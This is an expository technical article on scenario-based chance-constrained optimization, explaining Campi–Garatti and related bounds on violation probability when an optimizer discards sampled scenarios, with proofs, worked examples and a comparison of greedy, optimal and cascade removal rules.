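# Scenario-based safety certificates when the optimizer chooses which sampled scenarios to violate

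## Chance constraints, sampled scenarios and the two probabilities in a certificate

The scenario approach uses a finite random sample of possible situations to make a decision under uncertainty. The designer optimizes the decision against the sampled situations, then applies a theorem that bounds the probability of failure in a new situation. Control engineering researchers developed most of the theory in the 2000s, and its uses now include controller design, prediction from data and portfolio selection.

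In a variant called sampling-and-discarding, the optimizer looks at the whole sample and ignores some scenarios to reach a better objective. The bound on failure must then hold even though the optimizer chose which sampled scenarios to violate. The theory that determines whether the bound can hold, and what must be given up for it, is easier to understand first without discarding.

### The problem that sampling replaces

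Let x be the decision, a list of d real numbers, and let δ be one instance of the uncertain situation, which nature draws from a probability distribution P. For an investor x might be a set of holdings and δ a year's market returns. Each δ imposes a constraint: x must lie in some set X_δ of decisions that are acceptable in that situation. The violation probability V(x), or risk, is the probability that a δ drawn from P has a constraint that x breaks. A chance-constrained problem is then

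minimize the cost of x, subject to V(x) ≤ ε,

where the risk level ε is the largest violation probability that the designer will accept. It need not be tiny. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, treat ε as a dial that trades robustness for performance, and they expect its setting to differ a good deal between applications.

Allowing some failures can prevent a single rare situation from determining the whole decision, as it can in robust optimization, where x must satisfy the constraint for every possible δ. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2004) gives an extreme case in which δ is uniform on [0,1] and the goal is to minimize a number x that must be at least 1,000,000 when δ falls in the lowest millionth of the interval and at least 0 otherwise. The robust optimum is 1,000,000, but with any ε above one in a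 million the optimum is 0. Which answer is better depends on what happens in that millionth, and V(x) can't settle this because it measures how often x fails without weighting failures by severity.

Robust problems are also hard to solve, even when each constraint is easy to handle on its own. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) write, "Convex is easy, robust convex is difficult". (A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it; solvers for convex problems are fast and reliable.) Chance constraints do not remove the difficulty. Suppose that x must lie between 0 and 1 half the time and between 2 and 3 the other half, and set ε to one half. Both constraint sets are convex, but the decisions that meet the chance constraint form two separate intervals, which together are not convex. In realistic problems, the designer can choose which situations to give up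 in a vast number of ways. Each choice has its own region of acceptable decisions, and the union of these regions is generally not convex. Theorists have found easier special cases, but outside them Calafiore and Campi call the problem "extremely difficult to solve exactly". Often nobody knows P either, and then nobody can evaluate V(x) even for a given decision.

The scenario approach replaces the chance constraint with N ordinary constraints, one for each of N scenarios δ₁, …, δ_N drawn independently from P. The designer minimizes the objective subject to all N constraints. This is a standard convex program, and solvers easily handle thousands of constraints. Its solution is x*.

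Calafiore and Campi point out that P both generates the scenarios and defines the failure probability V(x*). The scenarios may come from a simulator or from recorded observations. With recorded observations, the designer never needs to write P down, because the bounds below are distribution-free, meaning that they hold whatever P is. The bounds also do not depend on the dimension of δ, whereas a grid over the possible values of δ grows exponentially with that dimension. The designer does need the N scenarios to be independent and future values of δ to come from the same P.

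### Two probabilities

For any fixed x, V(x) is a fixed number. The scenario solution x* is different, because it depends on which scenarios came up. Another draw would have led to another decision with another risk, so V(x*) is a random variable. An unlucky draw may miss the troublesome situations altogether, and the decision built on it will fail much more often than the designer intended. The theory cannot rule such draws out. It bounds their probability:

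Pr{V(x*) > ε} ≤ β,

where Pr refers to the draw of all N scenarios together and β is the confidence parameter. A scenario certificate is the statement that V(x*) is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, along with the assumptions on which it rests.

ε limits the probability that the decision fails in a new scenario, and β limits the probability of drawing a sample that leads to a decision whose risk exceeds ε. If a thousand teams each drew their own scenarios and computed a decision for the same problem, with ε = 20% and β = 3.5%, on average at most 35 of them would get a decision with risk above 20%. Those teams could not tell this from their own samples. The other teams' decisions could still fail in up to one in five new scenarios without contradicting the certificate.

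A certificate that states 99.999% confidence but gives no ε is therefore close to worthless, because ε is the number that matters to whoever has to live with the decision. In practice designers set β low enough to ignore. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, a software toolbox for scenario optimization, give 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ as typical, and Campi and Garatti use 10⁻¹⁰ in their examples. But a β of 10⁻¹⁰ assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from the P that will govern the future, and a reasonable person's doubt about that assumption will usually be many orders of magnitude larger than 10⁻¹⁰.

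### Support constraints and the basic bound

The designer can guarantee something about the infinitely many scenarios that were not drawn because only a few of the N sampled scenarios determine the solution. A sampled constraint is a support constraint if removing it changes the solution. Calafiore and Campi proved that a convex program in d variables has at most d support constraints, however large N is.

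In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, Campi and Garatti look for the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points in the plane. The decision has three variables, which are the slope of the strip's middle line, its height and the half-width. Three points determine the strip, and deleting any of the other 1,647 would not change it. The problem is fully supported, meaning it has exactly d support constraints with probability one. Finding the smallest disk around the points also involves three variables (two for the centre, one for the radius), but sometimes two far-apart points determine the disk on their own, so that problem is not fully supported.

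A closely related idea is the compression set, a small group of scenarios that gives the same decision as the full sample when the designer optimizes against that group alone. The support constraints usually form such a set, but not always. If the same scenario appears twice in the sample, removing either copy doesn't change the decision, so neither copy is a support constraint, but the decision may still depend on keeping one of them.

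Calafiore and Campi derived a first bound from the limit of d support constraints. They draw N + 1 scenarios, set one aside, solve the problem with the other N, and check whether the solution violates the one set aside. A violation is possible only if the scenario set aside is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1 scenarios, and there are at most d of those. Each of the N + 1 scenarios is equally likely to be the one set aside, so the probability of a violation, averaged over samples, is at most d/(N + 1).

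This bounds only the mean of V(x*). To get a bound in terms of ε and β, they applied Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its mean divided by ε. Therefore, N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 scenarios suffice. For two variables and ε = β = 0.01, that is 19,999 scenarios. The requirement grows in proportion to 1/β, so very high confidence requires impractically many scenarios.

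The result that later work builds on is sharper. Campi and Garatti showed that for every convex problem satisfying certain regularity conditions

Pr{V(x*) > ε} ≤ Σ C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. The right-hand side is the probability that an event of chance ε happens fewer than d times in N independent trials. In the two-variable case with ε = β = 0.01, about 660 scenarios are now enough. For fully supported problems the inequality is an equality, so no one can improve the bound without using some further fact about the problem at hand.

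The proof for fully supported problems is worth following, because it explains why P drops out.

1. Solve the problem with only d scenarios, and let F be the probability distribution of the resulting violation probability. At this point F is unknown.
2. Now draw m scenarios, with m at least d. Exactly one group of d among them consists of the support constraints. A particular group has that role when the decision built from it alone satisfies all the other m − d scenarios. If that decision has violation probability α, this happens with probability (1 − α)^(m−d).
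3. There are C(m,d) possible groups, all equally likely to have the role, and their probabilities add up to one. So C(m,d) ∫ (1 − α)^(m−d) dF(α) = 1, with the integral running from 0 to 1, and this holds for every m from d upwards.
4. Only one distribution on [0,1] satisfies all these equations at once, namely F(α) = α^d. The cost, the shape of the constraints and P itself have no influence on it.
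5. Set m = N, keep only the part of the integral where α exceeds ε, and integrate by parts. The binomial sum above comes out.

For problems that are not fully supported, Campi and Garatti shift the constraints by small random amounts, prove the bound for the shifted problem, and let the shifts shrink to zero. Having fewer support constraints than a fully supported problem can strengthen the guarantee but never weaken it.

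The regularity conditions should be checked before anyone signs a certificate. Every program that the sampling could produce must have a solution and a feasible region with a nonempty interior. If there are several optimal solutions, a fixed tie-break rule, such as taking the one closest to the origin, is enough. Problems that minimize a worst-case cost generally meet these conditions, since a high enough cost level satisfies any finite set of scenarios, but other problems may not. In *Random Convex Programs*, Calafiore (2010) objected that the feasibility condition excludes important classes, including linear programs with Gaussian uncertainty. He added that an extension Campi and Garatti had sketched without a formal proof appears to be incorrect. His own theory does not need the feasibility condition, but an infeasible program can have d + 1 support constraints, so the count that enters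 the bound may rise by one.

### How the bounds developed

Campi and Garatti trace chance constraints to a 1958 paper by Charnes, Cooper and Symonds on scheduling heating oil production, which put a separate probability on each constraint. In 1965 Miller and Wagner considered constraints that must hold jointly, and from 1970 Prékopa developed a general theory, including log-concavity conditions that make a large class of these problems tractable. Calafiore and Campi's sampling bound on the mean appeared online in 2004 and in print in 2005. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) applied the method to control problems with a stronger bound, C(N,d)(1 − ε)^(N−d), and Campi and Garatti's binomial sum followed in 2008. With ten variables, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, the 2005 bound requires about 100 million scenarios, the 2006 bound 8,675 and the 2008 bound 2,942.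 For the strip around 1,650 points, with ε = 0.01, the 2006 bound gives a meaningless confidence of −47.4, while the binomial sum gives 1 − 10⁻⁵. Two papers then extended the theory to discarded scenarios: Campi and Garatti's, online in October 2010 and in print in 2011, and Calafiore's, in December 2010. Wooding and colleagues see a later turning point in bounds that replace d with the complexity of the solution, which the designer observes only after solving the problem.

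### A threshold example

Even a one-variable problem shows why discarding is needed. In an appendix to their sampling-and-discarding paper, Campi and Garatti minimize x subject to x ≥ δ, where δ is uniform on [0,1]. Here x could be the height of a barrier and δ the highest water level of the year, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The barrier fails when δ exceeds x, so the probability of failure is V(x) = 1 − x. At ε = 0.2, the exact solution to the chance-constrained problem is x = 0.8.

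Suppose the designer does not know this and has 15 scenarios. Enforcing all of them makes x* the largest of the 15. There is one variable and one support constraint, the largest scenario, so the problem is fully supported and the basic bound is exact. With d = 1, only the term i = 0 remains, and the probability that V(x*) exceeds 0.2 is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. A direct calculation gives the same result, because the risk exceeds 0.2 exactly when all 15 scenarios fall below 0.8.

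The certificate is valid, but the barrier is higher than it needs to be. The designer was willing to accept a risk of 20%, but the mean risk is 1/16, or 6.25%, and in half of all samples the risk is below about 4.5%. More data raises the barrier further if every scenario is enforced. With 552 scenarios, the barrier averages 0.998 and the mean risk drops to 0.18%. The probability of exceeding the permitted risk is then about 10⁻⁵³, which is far more confidence than anyone needs.

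Now let the optimizer discard the k largest scenarios. The next largest becomes the solution. Its risk is one minus that value, which is the (k + 1)-th smallest of N independent uniform numbers, and a standard result on ordered samples gives such a number a Beta(k + 1, N − k) distribution, with mean (k + 1)/(N + 1). The risk exceeds ε exactly when at most k of the N scenarios fall above 1 − ε, so

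Pr{V(x*) > ε} = Σ C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to k.

Campi and Garatti sample N = 552 scenarios and discard k = 93 of them, which makes the chance that the violation probability exceeds 0.2 practically the same as with 15 scenarios and no discards.

| | N = 15, k = 0 | N = 552, k = 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of V(x*) | Beta(1, 15) | Beta(94, 459) |
| Probability that V(x*) exceeds 0.2 | 3.5% | 3.4% |
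| Mean of V(x*) | 6.25% | 17.0% |
| Standard deviation of V(x*) | 5.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Mean barrier height (exact optimum 0.8) | 0.938 | 0.830 |

At ε = 0.2 the two designs have nearly the same certificate, but the first uses on average 31% of the permitted risk and the second 85%. The second can discard scenarios and keep its certificate because its sample is large. Among 552 scenarios, the share that falls above a given level stays close to its true probability, so the optimizer can go nearer to the limit without often crossing it. With 15 scenarios, discarding even one would raise the probability of exceeding 0.2 from 3.5% to 16.7%. Even with the large sample some margin remains, since the optimizer discards 16.8% of the scenarios and the certificate is for 20%.

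The example understates the risk of discarding scenarios because it has only one variable. The optimizer can then violate exactly k scenarios only by discarding the k largest. With two or more variables, it can choose among many groups of k, each leading to a different decision. If it searches them for the lowest objective value, it may pick a decision whose violation rate in the sample is unusually low compared with its true violation probability. The general bound for discarding therefore multiplies a binomial sum by a factor that grows with k.

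## Computing the bound when any rule may discard scenarios

Campi and Garatti proved the bound for discarded scenarios as Theorem 2.1 of their sampling-and-discarding paper. It holds for every removal rule, so whoever issues or checks a certificate needs to know how many scenarios the rule discarded, but not how it chose them. To cover every rule, the bound includes a single binomial coefficient, which loosens it modestly when the decision has few variables and heavily when it has many.

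### The theorem and its conditions

The designer draws N scenarios. A removal rule, which may be any procedure at all, looks at them and picks k to discard. The decision x* is the optimum of the program that keeps the other N − k constraints. If N and k satisfy

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, with i running from 0 to k + d − 1,

then V(x*) is at most ε with confidence 1 − β.

The sum has the same form as in the basic bound, but with the number of discarded scenarios added to the number of variables. The combinatorial factor in front of the sum is new. It equals 1 when k = 0, so the bound reduces to the basic one. It also equals 1 when d = 1, for any k, so the theorem gives the exact probability for the one-variable barrier.

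Like the basic bound, this bound requires convex constraints, independent scenarios, feasibility, and a unique solution. It also requires that, with probability one, the final decision violate every scenario that the rule discarded.

The theorem treats N and k as fixed, so the designer should choose them before looking at the sample. Campi and Garatti suggest taking N as large as the solver can handle, setting ε to the acceptable risk and β to a negligible value such as 10⁻¹⁰, and then computing the largest k that the condition allows. The left-hand side grows with k, so a program can increase k from zero until the condition fails. If N and k are given instead, the left-hand side falls as ε rises, so bisection finds the smallest ε that the designer may certify. With many variables, the factor becomes very large and the sum very small, so it is safer to add their logarithms than to multiply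 them.

Calafiore separately derived the same bound, with two differences. He requires the removal rule to ignore the order in which the scenarios arrive, a restriction that Campi and Garatti's proof does not need. He also replaces d with the largest number of support constraints the problem can have, which improves the bound when that number is smaller than d. Where infeasible programs raise the number to d + 1, the bound usually changes little. With 2,000 scenarios, 90 of them discarded, and β = 10⁻¹⁰, increasing the number from 5 to 6 raises the certified ε from 9.8% to 10.1%.

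### Why the removal rule drops out

The proof starts from a set of discarded scenarios that nobody chose by looking at the data.

1. Fix a set I of k positions in the sample before drawing it, say the first k. Let x_I be the optimum of the program with the other N − k scenarios. The scenarios in I had no influence on x_I, so for this decision they are k new, independent situations.
2. Suppose that V(x_I) = v. Each scenario in I then violates x_I with probability v, and all k of them do so with probability v^k.
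3. The decision x_I is itself an ordinary scenario solution, built from N − k scenarios with none discarded, so the basic bound limits how often its risk is large. Since v^k increases with v, the worst case is the distribution of v for which the basic bound is exact, that of a fully supported problem. Its density is d · C(N−k,d) · v^(d−1) · (1 − v)^(N−k−d).
4. Multiply this density by v^k and integrate from ε to 1. The result limits the probability that x_I violates all of I and also has a risk above ε. Integration by parts turns it into the binomial sum from the theorem, multiplied by d · C(N−k,d) / [(k + d) · C(N,k+d)].
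5. Now let a rule choose with the data in view. Whatever it does, it ends with some set I of k scenarios, and the decision x_I violates all of them. If that decision has a risk above ε, the event in step 4 has happened for at least one I. There are C(N,k) possible sets, so the probability is at most C(N,k) times the bound in step 4. The coefficients cancel and leave C(k+d−1, k).

The proof uses the rule only in step 5, and requires only that it pick some set. With confidence 1 − β, every decision reachable by discarding exactly k scenarios and violating all of them therefore has a risk of at most ε. The bound would hold even if someone who knew P computed the true risk of each of these decisions and deliberately chose the worst. It also doesn't depend on the computing power used in the search. A designer can write the removal rule after studying the sample, or run twenty rules with the same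 k and keep the best objective value, because every rule produces a decision from the same set of candidates.

Every candidate in the collection is the exact optimum of one fixed program with k of its constraints removed. If the designer adds a variable or rewrites the constraints after seeing the results, the new decision is not in the collection. The collection also excludes any decision that a heuristic returns without solving the reduced program to optimality. The designer can compare several values of k, but each value compared lowers the confidence in the bound.

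Step 5 is a union bound, which adds up the probabilities of many bad events as if they never overlapped. Such a bound would normally be useless with this many sets, about 10¹⁵⁸ for N = 2,000 and k = 90. It is useful here because of the factor v^k, which accounts for how rarely the optimum computed without a set of 90 scenarios violates all 90. Setting ε to zero in the proof shows that the expected number of sets for which this happens is at most C(k+d−1, k), or about three million for d = 5.

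*On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) gives a two-variable example in which the candidate solutions are easy to count. The problem is to find the shortest interval that contains N points drawn uniformly from [0,1]. An optimal interval that misses exactly k points must leave out the j lowest and the k − j highest, for some j from 0 to k. This gives k + 1 candidates, which matches the combinatorial factor for d = 2, C(k+1, k) = k + 1.

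The interval problem also shows that an optimizer needs no knowledge of P to find a risky decision. Because the points are uniform, the probability that a new point falls outside an interval is one minus its length. The shortest candidate, which is the one the optimizer wants, is always the riskiest. For a single discarded point the probability that its risk exceeds ε works out exactly as

2(1 − ε)^N + N(N − 1)ε²(1 − ε)^(N−2) − (1 − 2ε)^N.

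With N = 200 and ε = 0.1, this probability is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the designer had decided in advance to always drop the highest point, the probability would be 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is the binomial sum alone. The theorem's bound is twice that sum, 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. The factor of two is therefore nearly tight here, because choosing the better of two intervals after seeing the data almost doubles the probability of a bad one.

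The count becomes more pessimistic as k grows because neighbouring candidates share nearly all their discarded points. They therefore tend to be bad in the same samples, and the union bound counts each of those samples once for every bad candidate.

### Discarded scenarios that the decision satisfies

The proof gets the factor v^k from the requirement that x* violate every discarded scenario, a condition Romao and colleagues call instrumental. Without it, step 5 would sum the probability that x_I has a risk above ε over all 10¹⁵⁸ sets, with no factor to shrink the terms. The total would exceed one for any ε worth certifying.

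Campi and Garatti consider the condition very natural, since the point of removing a constraint is to improve the objective by violating it. A reasonable rule can still fail to meet it. For example, a greedy rule removes scenarios one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most improves the objective. If the rule is used to fit a strip around a cloud of points, a point that lay above an early strip can end up inside a later one, after further removals have let the strip tilt. The rule has then discarded k points, but the final strip misses only k − 1.

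The remedy is to evaluate the final decision on each of the k discarded scenarios. If the decision satisfies one of them, that scenario can be put back without changing the decision, because adding a constraint that the optimum already satisfies cannot move the optimum. The rule then removes another scenario, and one solves the problem again and repeats the test until the decision violates exactly k scenarios. Campi and Garatti propose building this check into the removal rule itself. Each test takes k constraint evaluations, and each extra removal requires a new solution. An auditor who has the data and the final decision can repeat the evaluations without knowing the rule.

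Repeated scenarios can make the test impossible to pass, because a decision violates either every copy of a scenario or none, and there may be no decision that violates exactly k scenarios. The theorem requires only that such samples have probability zero. This is realistic for continuous quantities from a simulator, but less so for measurements rounded to one decimal place.

The same proof then still gives a usable bound. Suppose the rule discards k scenarios and the decision violates j of them. Putting the satisfied ones back leaves the decision unchanged, so it is also the optimum with only those j removed. Summing the left-hand side of the theorem over j = 0, 1, …, k therefore covers every possible outcome. In the regression example below, at k = 90, the sum is less than twice its last term, and doubling β hardly matters because it is only 10⁻¹⁰. The designer should not count the violated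 scenarios afterwards and use that number for k as though it had been fixed from the start.

### The regression example

Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem with 2,000 points (u, y) drawn from a distribution unknown to the designer. They predict y from u with a strip around a cubic curve. The optimization variables are the curve's four coefficients and the strip's half-width, so d = 5. Each point imposes the constraint that its vertical distance from the curve is at most the half-width, which the optimizer minimizes. The violation probability is the probability that the next point falls outside the strip. The prediction is precise if the strip is narrow and reliable if the violation probability is small.

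The strip is 6.08 wide when it contains all 2,000 points. Campi and Garatti then greedily removed up to 90 points and computed the certified ε for each row of the table with β = 10⁻¹⁰, so all ten rows hold together with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. The table combines their results with the share of the sample that each strip misses and the combinatorial factor C(k+4, 4).

| Discarded points k | Share of sample missed | Strip width | Combinatorial factor | Certified ε |
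|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.08 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.32 | 1,001 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 1.0% | 3.90 | 10,626 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 1.5% | 3.46 | 46,376 | 0.051 |
| 40 | 2.0% | 3.08 | 135,751 | 0.059 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 2.84 | 316,251 | 0.068 |
| 60 | 3.0% | 2.54 | 635,376 | 0.075 |
| 70 | 3.5% | 2.36 | 1,150,626 | 0.083 |
| 80 | 4.0% | 2.14 | 1,929,501 | 0.090 |
| 90 | 4.5% | 2.06 | 3,049,501 | 0.097 |

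The first ten removals narrow the strip by 29% and raise the certified ε by 1.4 percentage points. The last ten narrow it by less than 4% and raise ε by another 0.7 points. A few outlying points determine the width of the full strip, so once they are gone, each further removal narrows it less. The designer reads the width directly from the solution and needs the theorem only for the last column.

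Solving the condition for k = 90 gives ε = 0.0977, which the published table lists as 0.097. Rounding down is harmless in an illustration, but in a certificate ε should be rounded up, here to 0.098.

At k = 90 the strip misses 4.5% of the sample, and the certificate allows for 9.8%. Most of the difference would remain even if the optimizer had no freedom to choose which points to miss. If someone fixed a strip before drawing the 2,000 points and it then missed 90 of them, the number of misses would be an ordinary binomial count. At a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the upper bound for this strip would still be about 8.1%, because it has to hold even if the sample happens to contain unusually few misses. Fitting five variables to the data adds four to the upper limit of the sum and raises ε to 8.4%. The factor of three million, which accounts for the free choice of the 90 points, raises it to 9.8%.

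A factor of three million adds only 1.4 percentage points to ε because binomial tails fall steeply. The sum must be below 10⁻¹⁰ divided by 3.05 million, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and a slightly larger ε achieves that. For the same reason, accepting less confidence would lower the certified ε only a little, to 8.7% at k = 90 with β = 10⁻⁵.

The number of variables, d, matters more, and the factor depends on it much more strongly than the sum does. Campi and Garatti argue that discarding makes the bound less conservative across different problems. Without discarding, the bound counts d support constraints even in problems that have far fewer, which may make the certificate much more conservative. With discarding, the upper limit of the sum is k + d − 1, where the designer knows k exactly and d often adds little. This is right about the sum, but the argument does not cover the factor.

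Suppose the decision had 50 variables instead of 5, again with N = 2,000, k = 90 and β = 10⁻¹⁰. The factor becomes C(139, 49), which is about 10³⁸, and the certified ε rises to about 18.3%, four times the share of the sample that the decision violates. The sum alone would give 11.2%, so free choice adds about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 5 variables.

### A formula for planning

The condition has no closed solution for k, but Campi and Garatti derive a simple sufficient one. Provided that εN is at least k + d − 1, the factor is at most (εN)^(d−1), and a standard inequality for binomial tails, the Chernoff bound, limits the sum to exp(−(εN − k − d + 1)² / (2εN)). Requiring the product of the two to be at most β and solving for k gives

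k ≤ εN − d + 1 − √( 2εN · ln( (εN)^(d−1) / β ) ).

The first term, εN, is the expected number of violations in the sample for a decision whose risk is exactly ε. The rest is a safety margin that grows roughly with the square root of N. The margin therefore shrinks relative to N, and the share k/N that the designer may discard approaches ε as N grows. No rule can have a better limit, because a decision with risk ε violates a share ε of a very large sample.

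The fraction of scenarios that may be discarded approaches ε slowly as the sample grows, however. With ε = 0.1, d = 5 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula allows 63 discards from 2,000 scenarios (3.2%), 1,533 from 20,000 (7.7%) and 18,413 from 200,000 (9.2%). A designer with a simulator can use these figures to decide how many scenarios are worth generating, but one with a fixed record of observations must accept the gap that remains at that sample size.

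The formula relies on two rough inequalities, which make it conservative at moderate sample sizes. For 2,000 scenarios, it gives k = 63, while solving the original condition numerically gives k = 93. The formula is good enough for a first estimate of N, but a certificate based on it allows about a third fewer discards than the original condition permits.

### The riskiest rule and the remaining gap

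To find how much a better proof could improve on the theorem, Campi and Garatti consider a worst-case rule. It lists every decision that the optimizer could reach by discarding k scenarios and violating them all, and picks the one with the largest violation probability. Running this rule would require knowing P, but a bound that holds for any rule must hold for this one too.

For a fully supported problem, the inequality in step 3 of the proof is an equality, so the expected number of candidates with a risk above ε equals the combinatorial factor times the binomial sum. Such a problem has at most C(k+d−1, k) candidates. The probability that at least one candidate is too risky is therefore at least the expected number divided by this maximum, which equals the binomial sum. The rule picks a too-risky candidate whenever one exists, so its failure probability is also at least the binomial sum,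 and no bound that covers all rules and all convex problems can be smaller.

The true worst case thus lies between the sum and the sum multiplied by the factor. Campi and Garatti wrote in 2011 that nobody knew the exact value. In the regression example, the gap is a factor of three million in β, but it is narrower in the quantities a designer cares about. At k = 90, a proof that removed the factor would lower the certified ε from 9.8% to 8.4%. With ε held at 0.1, it would raise the permitted number of discards from 93 to 115. Campi and Garatti call their condition very tight based on such comparisons, which is fair for 5 variables but hard to agree with for 50, where ε is 11.2% without the factor and 18.3% with it.

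Romao and colleagues object that the argument for the lower bound is merely existential and specifies neither the class of problems nor the discarding mechanism. This seems a little harsh, since the proof does specify fully supported problems and a rule that picks the riskiest candidate. But they are right that the argument offers no usable rule for which a designer could leave out the factor. Romao and colleagues constructed such a rule, but it allows less freedom than the general theorem.

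## Choosing a removal rule

The general theorem certifies the same ε for every removal rule at a given k, so a designer who relies on it can choose a rule based only on objective value and computing time. Optimal removal gives the best objective value but usually takes too much computation, while greedy removal is practical. Removing all active constraints in turn takes the least computation and also has a stronger bound than the general theorem gives.

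To compare the rules, suppose the designer wants the shortest interval that contains all but two of the points 0, 1, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24. Greedy removal drops 24 and then 22, because at each step removing the highest point shortens the interval by 2 and removing the lowest shortens it by only 1. This leaves a length of 20. Removing both active constraints at once drops 0 and 24 and leaves a length of 21. The best choice is to drop 0 and 1, which leaves a length of 14. Greedy removal misses this because it considers one point at a time, and dropping 0 shortens the interval by only 1 unless 1 is dropped too.

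### Greedy removal

The greedy rule first solves the program with all N scenarios. It then re-solves it without each support constraint in turn, discards the constraint whose removal lowers the objective most, and repeats this k times. Only support constraints need testing, so each step has at most d candidates, however large N is.

Romao and colleagues count 1,101 programs to discard 100 scenarios with ten variables, which is one program at the start and d + 1 per discard. By the same count, the regression example with k = 90 and d = 5 takes 541 programs. Keeping the solution of the winning trial saves one program per discard.

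The general certificate covers the result if the final decision violates every discarded scenario. However, the objective may be far from the best possible. In the regression example, the greedy strip may be much wider than the narrowest one possible with 90 discards.

Campi and Garatti also suggest an intermediate rule that removes the best group of p scenarios at each step, with p much smaller than k. With p = 2, this rule finds the interval of length 14. The certificate stays the same, but each step takes more computation, because a fully supported problem with five variables has 15 candidate decisions for each pair removed, compared with 5 for a single scenario.

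### Optimal removal

Optimal removal finds the k scenarios whose removal lowers the objective most. The sampled problem is a chance-constrained problem in which δ takes only N values, so designers can solve it with existing methods for such problems, including integer programming.

An exact search only has to compare the decisions that violate exactly k scenarios, rather than try every set of k scenarios. In a fully supported problem, the number of these decisions equals the combinatorial factor, which is about three million in the regression example but far too large to search with 50 variables. Campi and Garatti concede that optimal removal can be impractical and present their result about it as mainly of theoretical interest.

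That result, their Theorem 6.1, is the only one in this section that limits the cost of the design as well as its risk. Let J*(ε) be the lowest cost that any decision with V(x) ≤ ε can achieve, and let ν be a margin between 0 and ε. If

C(k+d−1, k) · Σ C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) + Σ C(N,j) (ε − ν)ʲ (1 − ε + ν)^(N−j) ≤ β,

with i running from 0 to k + d − 1 and j from k + 1 to N, then with probability at least 1 − β the optimal-removal design has a risk of at most ε and costs no more than J*(ε − ν).

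The first sum is the general bound. The second comes from comparing the result with the true optimum at ε − ν, which the designer doesn't need to know. That optimum fails in at most a share ε − ν of all situations, and the number of sampled scenarios it violates is binomial. If that number is at most k, discarding those scenarios would do at least as well as the true optimum, and so does optimal removal, because it considers every set of k scenarios. The cost guarantee can therefore fail only when the number exceeds k, and the second sum bounds the probability of that.

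In the threshold example, discarding the k largest scenarios is the optimal rule. With N = 552, k = 93, ε = 0.2 and ν = 0.05, Campi and Garatti find that both guarantees hold together with probability 0.8648. When they do, the barrier's height lies between 0.80, the true optimum at a risk of 20%, and 0.85, the true optimum at 15%. The height falls below this range in 3.4% of samples and above it in 10.1%.

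The cost guarantee weakens quickly as the required confidence rises. If the regression example had used optimal removal, with k = 90 and β = 10⁻¹⁰ split evenly between the two sums, the certified ε would be about 9.8%. The theorem would then compare the strip's width only with that of the best strip whose risk is about 2.1%. A somewhat wider strip harms nobody, so it makes sense to accept less confidence on cost than on safety. If the designer allows a 1% chance that the cost guarantee fails, the comparison is with the best strip at about 3.5% risk.

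Campi and Garatti prove that for any ν, however small, some N and k satisfy the condition. Their explicit formulas show that about 86,000 scenarios suffice for ε = 0.1, ν = 0.02, d = 5 and β = 10⁻¹⁰. The optimizer would then have to find which several thousand of them are best to discard.

### Removing all active constraints in turn

The third rule solves the program, discards every constraint active at the solution, and repeats. Campi and Garatti list it among the rules their theorem covers. Romao and colleagues analysed a version that discards exactly d scenarios each time, and proved a better bound for it.

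Their cascade solves the program with all N scenarios and discards the d support constraints of the solution. It then solves the program with the remaining N − d scenarios, discards the d support constraints of the new solution, and so on. After k/d batches it solves one last program and keeps the result. If N is larger than k + d, then

Pr{V(x*) > ε} ≤ Σ C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to k + d − 1.

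This is the general bound without the combinatorial factor, which accounts for the optimizer's freedom to choose among many sets of k scenarios to remove. The factor is unnecessary for the cascade because the sample determines every batch.

The proof treats the whole run as the object to compress. For a fully supported problem it goes as follows.

1. The k discarded scenarios and the d support constraints of the last program reproduce every stage of the run. If the designer ran the cascade on these k + d scenarios alone, each stage would give the same decision as before.
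2. Let W be the probability that a new scenario violates at least one of the decisions in the run, including the intermediate ones. Such a scenario would have changed the run if it had been in the sample.
3. Exactly one group of k + d scenarios reproduces the run in this way. The argument for the basic bound then applies with k + d in place of d, and the probability that W exceeds ε equals the binomial sum above.
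4. A scenario that violates the final decision x* is among those counted in W, so V(x*) is at most W.

The proof doesn't use the probability v^k that a decision violates all k discarded scenarios, so the final decision need not violate them. Romao and colleagues draw a two-variable example with six scenarios, where the cascade discards four and the final decision satisfies one of those four. Under the general theorem, the designer would have to put that scenario back and remove another. The bound in this proof already counts it among the k + d scenarios that reproduce the run.

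Step 4 also shows why the bound can be loose: new scenarios that violate an intermediate decision but not the final one add to W without adding to the risk. If there are no such scenarios, V(x*) equals W and the bound is exact. This is true of the shortest-interval problem, where each interval in the run lies inside the one before it, so a point outside an earlier interval is also outside the last. Romao and colleagues calculated the distribution of the risk directly for uniform points and obtained the binomial sum. Therefore, no tighter bound holds for all convex problems.

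Unlike the worst-case rule behind Campi and Garatti's lower bound, the cascade of Romao and colleagues needs only the scenarios.

In the regression example, five points determine each strip, so the cascade discards 90 points in 18 batches. It solves 19 programs, while the greedy rule solves 541. With N = 2,000 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the certified ε is 8.4%, compared with 9.8% under the general theorem. However, the cascade may end with a wider strip than the greedy rule for the same k, because it discards all five support points at each stage, even those whose removal barely helps.

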